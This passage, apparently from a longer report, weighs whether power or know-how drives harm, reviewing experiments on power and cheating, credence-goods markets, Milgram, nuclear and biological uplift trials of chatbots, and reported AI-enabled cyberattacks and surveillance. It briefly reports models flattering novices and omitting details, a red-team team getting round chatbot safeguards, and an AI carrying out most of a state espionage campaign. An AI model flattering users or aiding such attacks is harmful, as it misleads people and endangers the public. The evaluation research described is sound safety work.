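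In one of Kim and Guinote's studies, 179 European employees threw a virtual die five times and reported the total. They needed 14 to qualify for a well-paid second task, but the program always produced a total of 12, so anyone who claimed 14 or more was lying. About 35 per cent did. People with power at work lied more often than the rest and were also more dominant. In another study, which included 500 people in work, supervisors admitted to breaking more Covid-19 lockdown rules than other employees did. In both studies, the link with power was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for dominance.

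They also ran two experiments in which they measured people's dominance and, at least a week later, assigned them power at random. In the first, 141 students became managers or assistants in an imaginary art gallery, and the managers were slightly less inclined than the assistants to excuse cheating. In the second, 178 working adults wrote about either having power over somebody or being in somebody's power, and which one they wrote about made no clear difference to how much they cheated on a puzzle. Dominance was weakly linked to excusing cheating in the first experiment and to cheating in the second.

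Kim and Guinote suggest that powerful people may be less honest because of the kind of people who seek power. But adjusting for dominance reduced the estimated effect of workplace power by only about a sixth in each survey. The remaining effect was too uncertain to be statistically significant, but it was not necessarily zero. In their experiments, the gallery managers could cheat the experimenters, whereas leaders in the Swiss experiments could take money from the people under them. Power may create opportunities to exploit subordinates without making people more dishonest in general.

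None of these studies followed people before and after a real promotion and compared them with equally qualified candidates who missed out. That would be a better test, ideally with a lottery deciding who was promoted.

Selection could still matter a lot at the top of a large organisation, because its effects build up with each promotion. Kim and Guinote cite research on the British civil service which found that managers were more dominant than the general public, and senior managers more so. As an invented example, suppose that 5 per cent of recruits are ruthless, and that at each promotion a ruthless person is one and a half times as likely as anyone else to move up. After five promotions, about 29 per cent of the people at that level would be ruthless.

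### Which findings hold up

The largest review of research on power is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples with 269,534 people, led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey. It found that power goes with more attention to rewards, more positive emotion and less inhibited behaviour, and that feelings account for more of the change in behaviour than thinking does. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever would normally be there. The meta-analysis linked power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

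Other reviews had less clear results. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helping. The effect depended partly on how visible the behaviour was to others. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, found that how powerful people felt predicted their behaviour better than their actual power did. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but its direct effect was to make them more restrained.

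Many experiments in this field asked people to remember having power instead of giving them any. Lammers and colleagues, who defend this method, acknowledge that some attempts to repeat its results have failed. They found that it works better when the memory comes easily, which could explain some of the failures. Research on social status has also been hard to repeat. In *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017) repeated an experiment in which people of higher status had been more willing to behave unethically, and found that effect in only one of four attempts. The Swiss results are more convincing than most because the leaders controlled real money, but these results also need to be repeated elsewhere.

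*When those who know do share* reports a series of experiments that combined power with private information. Participants held facts that their partners needed, and the experimenters counted how many important ones they shared. In the first experiment, when the instructions stressed the task, people with high power shared an average of 0.80 important facts and people with low power shared 1.71. This gap of 0.91 shrank to 0.47 in the second experiment and 0.34 in the third. The paper concludes that power does not undermine sharing, although the first experiment alone suggested that it does.

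### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A driver who takes a car to a garage often cannot tell whether it needs a new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. Economists call such services credence goods because the buyer has to take the seller's word. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) built a laboratory market for these services in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. The 936 students who took part traded for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers.

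In terms of car repairs, each buyer's car had a fault that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could tell which. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and a major one 6. The major repair fixed either fault, and a fixed car was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers could cheat by doing a minor repair on a major fault, doing a major repair on a minor fault, or charging for a major repair after doing a minor one. Unneeded major repairs were rare, but the other two kinds of cheating were common.

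Dulleck and colleagues then added four safeguards in every combination. Under liability, sellers had to fix the fault. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the repair they had actually done. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had used before, and with competition, they could choose among the four sellers.

| Safeguard | Buyers who traded | Major faults given a minor repair | Minor repairs charged as major | Share of possible gains achieved |
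|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |

Theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability. If a seller charges 6 points for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, each brings a profit of 4, so the seller has no reason to do the wrong one. Buyers who could see which repair they had received should have insisted on prices like these. But the most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave the seller a profit of 4 points on a minor repair and only 2 on a major one, and sellers did minor repairs when major ones were needed. Combining verifiability with reputation and competition helped, but the market still achieved only 46 per cent of the possible gains.

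Competition weakened the sellers' bargaining power without removing their information advantage over buyers. The average price paid fell from 7.1 points to 5.4, but sellers cheated on quality at least as often as before. On average, buyers would have been better off staying out of the market.

Not all sellers exploited their advantage. With no safeguards, 13 of the 48 did only minor repairs and always charged for major ones, and about as many did the right repair every time.

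Liability did so well partly because the software didn't allow a fault to be left unfixed. A real court has to find out that a seller cheated, and the harm may take decades to appear, as cancers from smoking did. The experiment shows which kind of cheating is most valuable to prevent, but not whether the law can prevent it.

### Taxis in Athens

All the sellers in that market knew more than the buyers, so the experiment could not show how they would have treated well-informed customers. *Don’t get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) describes a field experiment in Athens that tested this with taxi drivers. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, setting off in groups of three. One passenger in each group named only the destination, in Greek. The second also mentioned in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third gave the same information as the second in English. Fare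 rules are the same throughout Greece, so drivers could expect a Greek visitor to know them, but not a foreigner.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), passengers in Athens posed as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Most drivers were honest with all three. Drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, and the other two passengers' detours were about twice as long on average. Roughly one foreigner in five paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about one in twenty Greek speakers. The paper estimates that not knowing the fares raised the chance of being overcharged by about 15 percentage points.

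The detours are clearer evidence of the effect of knowledge, because the two Greek-speaking passengers differed only in what they said about knowing the city. Drivers may have overcharged foreigners because foreigners did not know the fares, but also because they seemed less likely to complain to the police, which is closer to a lack of power. *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* (Riley, 2017) reports that accountability also mattered in a later experiment with over 400 further rides, where drivers were much more likely to overcharge passengers who said that someone else was paying.

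In a working paper on the first 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) had also found that drivers cheated richer-looking passengers more, but that effect disappeared when the number of rides was doubled.

### When expertise commands obedience

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that he was studying how punishment affects learning. An experimenter told them to give a man in another room an electric shock each time he made a mistake, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. The experimenter could not fine, dismiss or arrest anyone who walked out. He had authority largely because he seemed to know what he was doing, so perceived knowledge gave him power.

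In the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 65 per cent of 40 volunteers gave another person what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 volunteers in total and found that 43.6 per cent went to 450 volts. The likelihood of continuing varied with eight factors, including how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how far away he was and how close the volunteer was to the victim.

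Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, dispute the common reading of Milgram's results as proof of blind obedience. They argue that people do harm when they identify with an authority who presents it as virtuous, in this case as a service to science. If so, people should obey more when the science is more prestigious. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested this with an online version of Milgram's procedure. In two studies, people went further when they thought they were helping neuroscience than when they thought they were helping social science, but this difference did not appear in a third.

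*Milgram's subjects were never aligned* (Robbins) describes a new analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of recordings from 136 of Milgram's original sessions, which checked whether volunteers followed the whole procedure or only gave the shocks. The seemingly obedient volunteers broke the rules most of the time, according to *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026). People devoted to science would presumably have taken more care over the learning test. Perhaps these volunteers just wanted to finish without a confrontation.

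Many volunteers also doubted that the shocks were real. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) reports Gina Perry's finding that those who believed the man was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. If belief caused the defiance, the experimenter's control over what volunteers knew was part of his power over them. But the volunteers reported their beliefs afterwards, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say they had never believed the shocks were real.

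### From a few dollars to large harms

In the first Swiss study, the best-paid leader earned only about nine dollars more than the worst-paid. Taking that much from a fellow student is weak evidence of a willingness to take a province's grain. The effect sizes also can't establish which advantage is more dangerous. Extra power raised selfish choices by 39 percentage points in Switzerland, while passengers' ignorance of the fares raised overcharging by 15 points in Athens, but only the drivers risked a penalty. The Swiss effect might also have been different if the researchers had added more or less power.

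The market experiments bear more directly on harm by companies, because a company can repeat a small deception with millions of customers. The stakes are higher in medicine than in taxi fares. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This is consistent with surgeons overtreating people who know less, although doctors' families may also differ in health or in their attitude to surgery.

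To carry out a mass killing, a leader needs enough willing people, but not a majority. Most of Milgram's volunteers eventually refused, yet if 44 per cent of people comply, asking 25 will produce about 11 helpers, and a government can ask many more. The true compliance rate could be much lower when nobody can doubt that the victims are suffering, or higher when refusal is dangerous.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has compared laboratory obedience with interviews of people who took part in the killings in Rwanda and Cambodia. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* describes her conclusion that we should believe those who say they were just following orders. In her experiments, brain activity differed between people who gave shocks on command and people who chose freely. This suggests that orders change how people experience their actions. The experiments cannot show whether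 a particular killer would have taken part without orders, and killers have a reason to blame their orders.

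## Trials of whether AI lets novices do expert work

If a lack of know-how stops most people from causing large harms, giving them that know-how should enable some of them to do so. Researchers can't ethically test this with a real weapon, so they have tested parts of it. They give some people expert help and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups write plans, answer specialists' questions or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

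### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials faced the same question in the 1960s, when they worried about which "Nth country" would build an atomic bomb next. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the project, explains that the supervisors communicated with the designers only in writing so that their facial expressions would not reveal secrets.

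Although the physicists were new to the field and bomb design had been secret for twenty years, they had a final design by the end of 1966, after three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran weapon designer at the laboratory, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

They were unusual newcomers, though. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could use the laboratory's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. They also never had to build anything, so they gained the know-how but not the power to make a weapon. The project's own estimate for a plant to make the explosive material was $60 million, well over half a billion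 dollars at today's prices, and running it would have taken several hundred people.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Frank did not believe that anyone could pass on the secret of the bomb in a few pages. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people thought it much harder to transfer understanding. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi generalized this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers rely on judgement learned through practice and from senior colleagues. If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, this judgement would die with its holders, and the world would have partly uninvented the bomb. The Livermore result is some evidence against this argument, since Dobson and Selden had no senior colleagues to learn from. But they did not have to machine a part or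 work out why two parts would not fit.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. One of her examples is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed by an institute in Russia. The institute sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Achieving production took five years, three of them spent adapting the process to the new site. She concludes that instructions from a chatbot would have the same limits as instructions on paper, because a novice could not tell which were wrong or how to adapt the right ones to local equipment.

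But the Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk had to supply an army. A terrorist might accept a far smaller amount of a less reliable product, so a small group may need to learn less than the difficulties at Stepnogorsk suggest.

Whether AI lets novices do expert work depends largely on which kind of tacit knowledge matters most. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink distinguished manual skill, which AI would probably not convey, from tricks that experts could describe but seldom write down, which it might. He thought AI might also replace some of the knowledge spread among specialists in different fields. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful about this, because she thinks a team creates knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

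Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, reply that safety assessments are wrong to assume that weapon makers need tacit knowledge. They point to the Norwegian extremist who made explosives without formal expertise and bombed Oslo in 2011. They also questioned three chatbots from 2024 about a difficult piece of virology and judged their answers accurate and complete enough for a motivated user.

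The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed, but not how many others tried and failed. His bomb killed eight people. He then killed 69 more, nearly all by shooting them, which took much less technical skill than building the bomb. The chatbot conversations show that much expert knowledge can be put into words, but finding out whether novices can use it requires watching them try.

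### Attack plans on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of the first controlled trials, which the research organisation RAND ran using two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four imaginary scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

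Eight experts judged how feasible each plan was on a scale of 1 to 9, four of them for biology and four for operations. The overall score was the geometric mean:

viability = √(biology × operations)

This scoring method gives an unbalanced plan a lower score than an ordinary average would. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3 overall instead of 5. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. No plan was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

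The trial had only four internet-only teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most teams also included someone with a background in biology, so they were not really novices. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots and gave each a chatbot. These teams finished last and third from last. Another added team, skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, had the highest score, apparently because it read scientific papers carefully. Its judges also skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

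OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 with 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students. Each worked alone to find information relevant to a biological threat, with or without the model. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) reports OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and objections to its statistics. OpenAI measured several outcomes, which raises the chance of finding an effect by luck, so it applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. This correction is sensible when testing a new drug, but in a search for danger it makes a real effect easier to miss.

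At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded from such studies that access to the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond access to the internet. This was a fair reading of the evidence, but the models soon changed. By April 2025, according to the forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity*, OpenAI thought its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism.

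### Expert tests and company trials in 2025

In the spring of 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses questions about practical laboratory problems to test what virologists learn at the bench. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the test. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the test's text-only questions, the best score more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

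Jasper Götting, one of the test's creators, was shocked at first. He came to think that people may call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind, whereas a model does not. This would explain the scores, but a written test can only measure knowledge that someone has managed to put into writing, not physical skills such as keeping a steady hand.

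The companies also ran trials with people. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In Anthropic's May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, graders gave plans by people who had the model an average of about 63 per cent, and plans by people who had only the internet about 25 per cent, a ratio that *how to solve ai biosecurity* puts at 2.53. A plan that scores two and a half times as high is not necessarily two and a half times as likely to work. Such trials were also small, often with eight to ten participants.

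A ratio also doesn't show the starting chance of success. Doubling a chance of one in a thousand adds one success per thousand attempts, while doubling a chance of 30 per cent adds 300. Partly to prevent this kind of confusion, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers stop saying "human uplift study" and instead name the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison.

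Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, without waiting for more precise figures. These included a program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons.

### Novices at a computer

Two larger trials appeared in February 2026. Both used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models cannot explain why their results differ.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having several AI models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

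People with AI had 4.16 times the odds of being correct (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts with the internet scored 22.2 per cent. The scores are low because an answer counts as correct only if the person picks out every true statement and no false one. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, so novices without AI did little better than chance. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, often less than the novices had.

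The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. Novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people without it scored 58 per cent and people with it scored 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, the models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding and explaining the right information. But part of the task's instructions was missing by mistake, so this result is weak evidence.

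### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

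Participants worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Before the trial, the researchers assumed certain success rates to decide how many people to recruit, and a separate group of experts and skilled forecasters made predictions.

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
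|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people succeeded, five without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anything from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.

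AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 points the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Anthropic's 2.53 falls just inside the top of that range, so the two trials do not contradict each other.

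The detailed results do not fully support either side of the tacit knowledge dispute. The researchers had expected novices to struggle to keep cells alive, because people usually learn this from a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. AI helped most with this hands-on task and least with one that depended heavily on analysis, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. The obstacle in that task was bad written advice, which better models could correct.

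However, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems can now help people solve problems in real time over video and audio, so AI may be catching up with videos as a way to learn these skills.

### Why paper and laboratory disagree

Experts write the questions in a test like SecureBio's, so the model gets a precise description in the right technical terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no better at keeping cells alive, and 40 per cent of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work.

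Laboratory work also depends on its weakest step. Suppose a job has three steps, which novices get right 50, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. They complete the whole job 2.5 per cent of the time. If AI raises the first two figures to 90 per cent but doesn't change the third, the overall rate more than triples, to 8.1 per cent. The novices would look almost like experts on a written test of the first two steps, but more than nine in ten would still fail to complete the job in the laboratory.

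Both results can therefore be right. A high test score shows that useful knowledge is available to someone who can ask for it, but the laboratory trial shows that many novices in 2025 could not turn that knowledge into finished work.

### Newer models and trained users

Companies have since released much more capable models, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to the most AI can now do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the Beam model among the highest scorers on the Virology Capabilities Test, though only on the 107 of 279 questions that need no images. That score added little new information, because models had by then been beating experts on the test for more than a year.

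Exercises with experienced people are more informative. Transformer reports that Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, two models from around the start of 2026. The models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. Anthropic said it was not sure how such results translate to the real world.

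*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may gain too. Amodei similarly thinks that models without safeguards were nearing the point where they could take someone with a scientific or technical degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

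This matters for his argument that AI will separate ability from good character. If the main beneficiaries already have a relevant degree, the number of capable people grows by a large factor, but many of the newcomers, like the virologists, have careers to lose. The danger would be greater if AI became good enough to help people who cannot judge its answers. Better models might help them by making fewer mistakes, and AI agents might help by doing more of the work.

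### Motive, materials, persistence and detection

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six factors, from the number of people with the intent and resources, through their technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The trials with novices mostly measure technical success. If AI multiplied the chance of technical success by 1.4 and changed nothing else, expected deaths would rise by the same factor. But Sandbrink warned that AI could also encourage more people to try by making the work look more achievable. If the number of attempts doubled as well, expected deaths would rise by a factor of 2.8. If the police then stopped half of those attempts, the factor would fall back to 1.4. Trials with volunteers cannot measure how many people would make an attempt or how many the police would stop.

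The best evidence on motive comes from people who already have biological training. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and biological attacks are still extremely rare. This suggests that know-how alone seldom leads to an attack, at least among trained biologists.

Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The difficulty of getting fissile material still keeps home-made atomic bombs out of reach, but there is no equally strong barrier to making biological weapons. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order for DNA that included the sequence of a dangerous virus. In early 2026 no American law required suppliers to screen their orders.

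The trial offers weak evidence about whether novices would persist in a real attempt. Participants received an hourly wage and ran no risk of arrest, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A real attempt would probably take longer and be lonelier, though someone obsessed with carrying out an attack might keep going when a student would not.

AI could make attackers easier or harder to detect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that even the threat of an inspection has led secret programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy material, and police pressure disrupted Aum Shinrikyo in the same way. AI might help an attacker hide purchases and work with fewer accomplices who could inform on them. But anyone who asks a company's chatbot for help leaves a record of their questions on the company's computers, unlike someone reading in a library. That record helps only if the company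 checks it, and the company has no record if the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on a private machine.

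## Records of harm done with deployed AI

By late 2026, companies, police and journalists had described many cases of people using AI to do harm outside a laboratory. These cases can be sorted by what the actor lacked before using AI, which could be know-how or one of three forms of power (access, money or authority). They support the knowledge account if AI mostly supplies missing know-how, but much less if it mostly saves wages for people who could already do the job.

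### Criminals and small groups

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, describes attacks using software that lets an AI model carry out much of a break-in by itself. Developers built such software so that organisations could test their own defences, but attackers now combine it with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

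The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it also said the tools provided "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

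Both statements can be true if attackers had been short of labour. A burglar who can pick locks can try only a few doors a night. With a thousand tireless assistants, he could try every door in the city, even if none of them picked locks better than he does. Labour on that scale used to require a large payroll, so these attackers have gained something closer to power than to knowledge.

The FBI puts more weight on know-how. Its alert of the same month, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), concerns one free tool that appeared in July and, according to the FBI, lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the tool in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version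 remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet.

The two agencies may have different people in mind. The NCSC compared the tools with what a typical attacker already has, while the FBI described what the tools offer a beginner. Neither said how many attackers were beginners, so we can't tell from their statements whether AI is creating new attackers or making existing ones more productive.

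On 5 December, the FBI's next warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), described AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. An executive order tells the FBI to call AI "super intelligence", so the term is not a judgement of how capable the systems were. Skinner (2026) pointed out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI had not identified the people responsible, so outsiders cannot tell what the attackers lacked before they used AI.

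Developers can see more of what their users know. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal based in Britain who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic judged that this person depended on its model, Claude, to make the software work. The seller clearly lacked know-how. The buyers may have lacked it too, but they could have bought ransomware from somebody else before AI existed.

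*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

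Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. One would expect this if AI were making up for missing skill. But much of the score reflects what users asked Claude to do, not what they achieved, so an unskilled user who made alarming requests could score highly without harming anybody. Claude also graded users' skill from their requests.

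The rise in scores is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and a larger share of risky accounts does not necessarily mean there were more attackers. Most users wanted help preparing. About 69 per cent had AI develop tools such as malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. In the second half of the year, more users with low or moderate skill used AI in live operations.

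AI can do more for an unskilled hacker than it did for the novices in the laboratory trial, who had to carry out its advice by hand. Hacking is done on a computer, so the model can do the work directly, and the user may never need to understand it. Nielsen's and Joy's worry about know-how therefore applies sooner to computer crime than to biology, although a typical computer crime does much less damage.

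Defence also seems easier. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that current tools are easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the centre's head, Richard Horne, blames the growing risk on weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". But one of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and future tools may be quieter.

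### States that spy

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group's operators chose the targets and, according to Guru and colleagues, directed the final removal of data. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

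This group got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 of the techniques that Guru and colleagues counted, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Unusually, the group connected Claude to existing tools so that the AI could carry out one stage after another with little supervision. Building that system took know-how, which the group already had or could hire. Claude probably supplied labour, which a state could already afford. Anthropic said Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret.

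States can lack know-how too. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies to earn money for their government. North Korea used to spend years training such workers, and the number it could train limited the scheme. With AI, people who could not write basic code or professional English could do the job. The North Korean government had complete authority over its workers, but before AI too few of them had the skills, so K was the smaller term in harm = min(P, K).

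The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but will not change their goals. If so, the harm will depend largely on who already has harmful goals and the means to pursue them. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that most nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain now trace back to hostile governments. Those incidents include attacks with and without AI.

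### States that watch their own people

The best-documented large-scale use of software for repression is in Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on residents and flags some of them for investigation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the system's mobile app and had a security company reverse-engineer it. Officials received instructions through the app to investigate people who used too much electricity or seldom socialised with their neighbours.

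According to a secret Chinese bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the detention camps, and arrested or criminally detained another 706. Together, these two groups made up about two-thirds of the people flagged.

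The Chinese state already had the police, the camps and the authority to fill them, but it lacked detailed information about millions of people and a quick way to sort through it. The platform supplied both. The state also knew which habits would make residents suspects, while the residents did not. But the app often applied simple rules, such as checking whether a car's driver was also its registered owner, and officials entered much of the data by hand. The case is therefore strong evidence about unchecked power and weaker evidence about what advanced AI adds.

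In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared records of unrest in the rest of China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems. Governments bought more after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. This is modest evidence about repression, since prevented protests leave no victims to count, but it suggests that a government can use AI to weaken protest, one of the few checks on its power.

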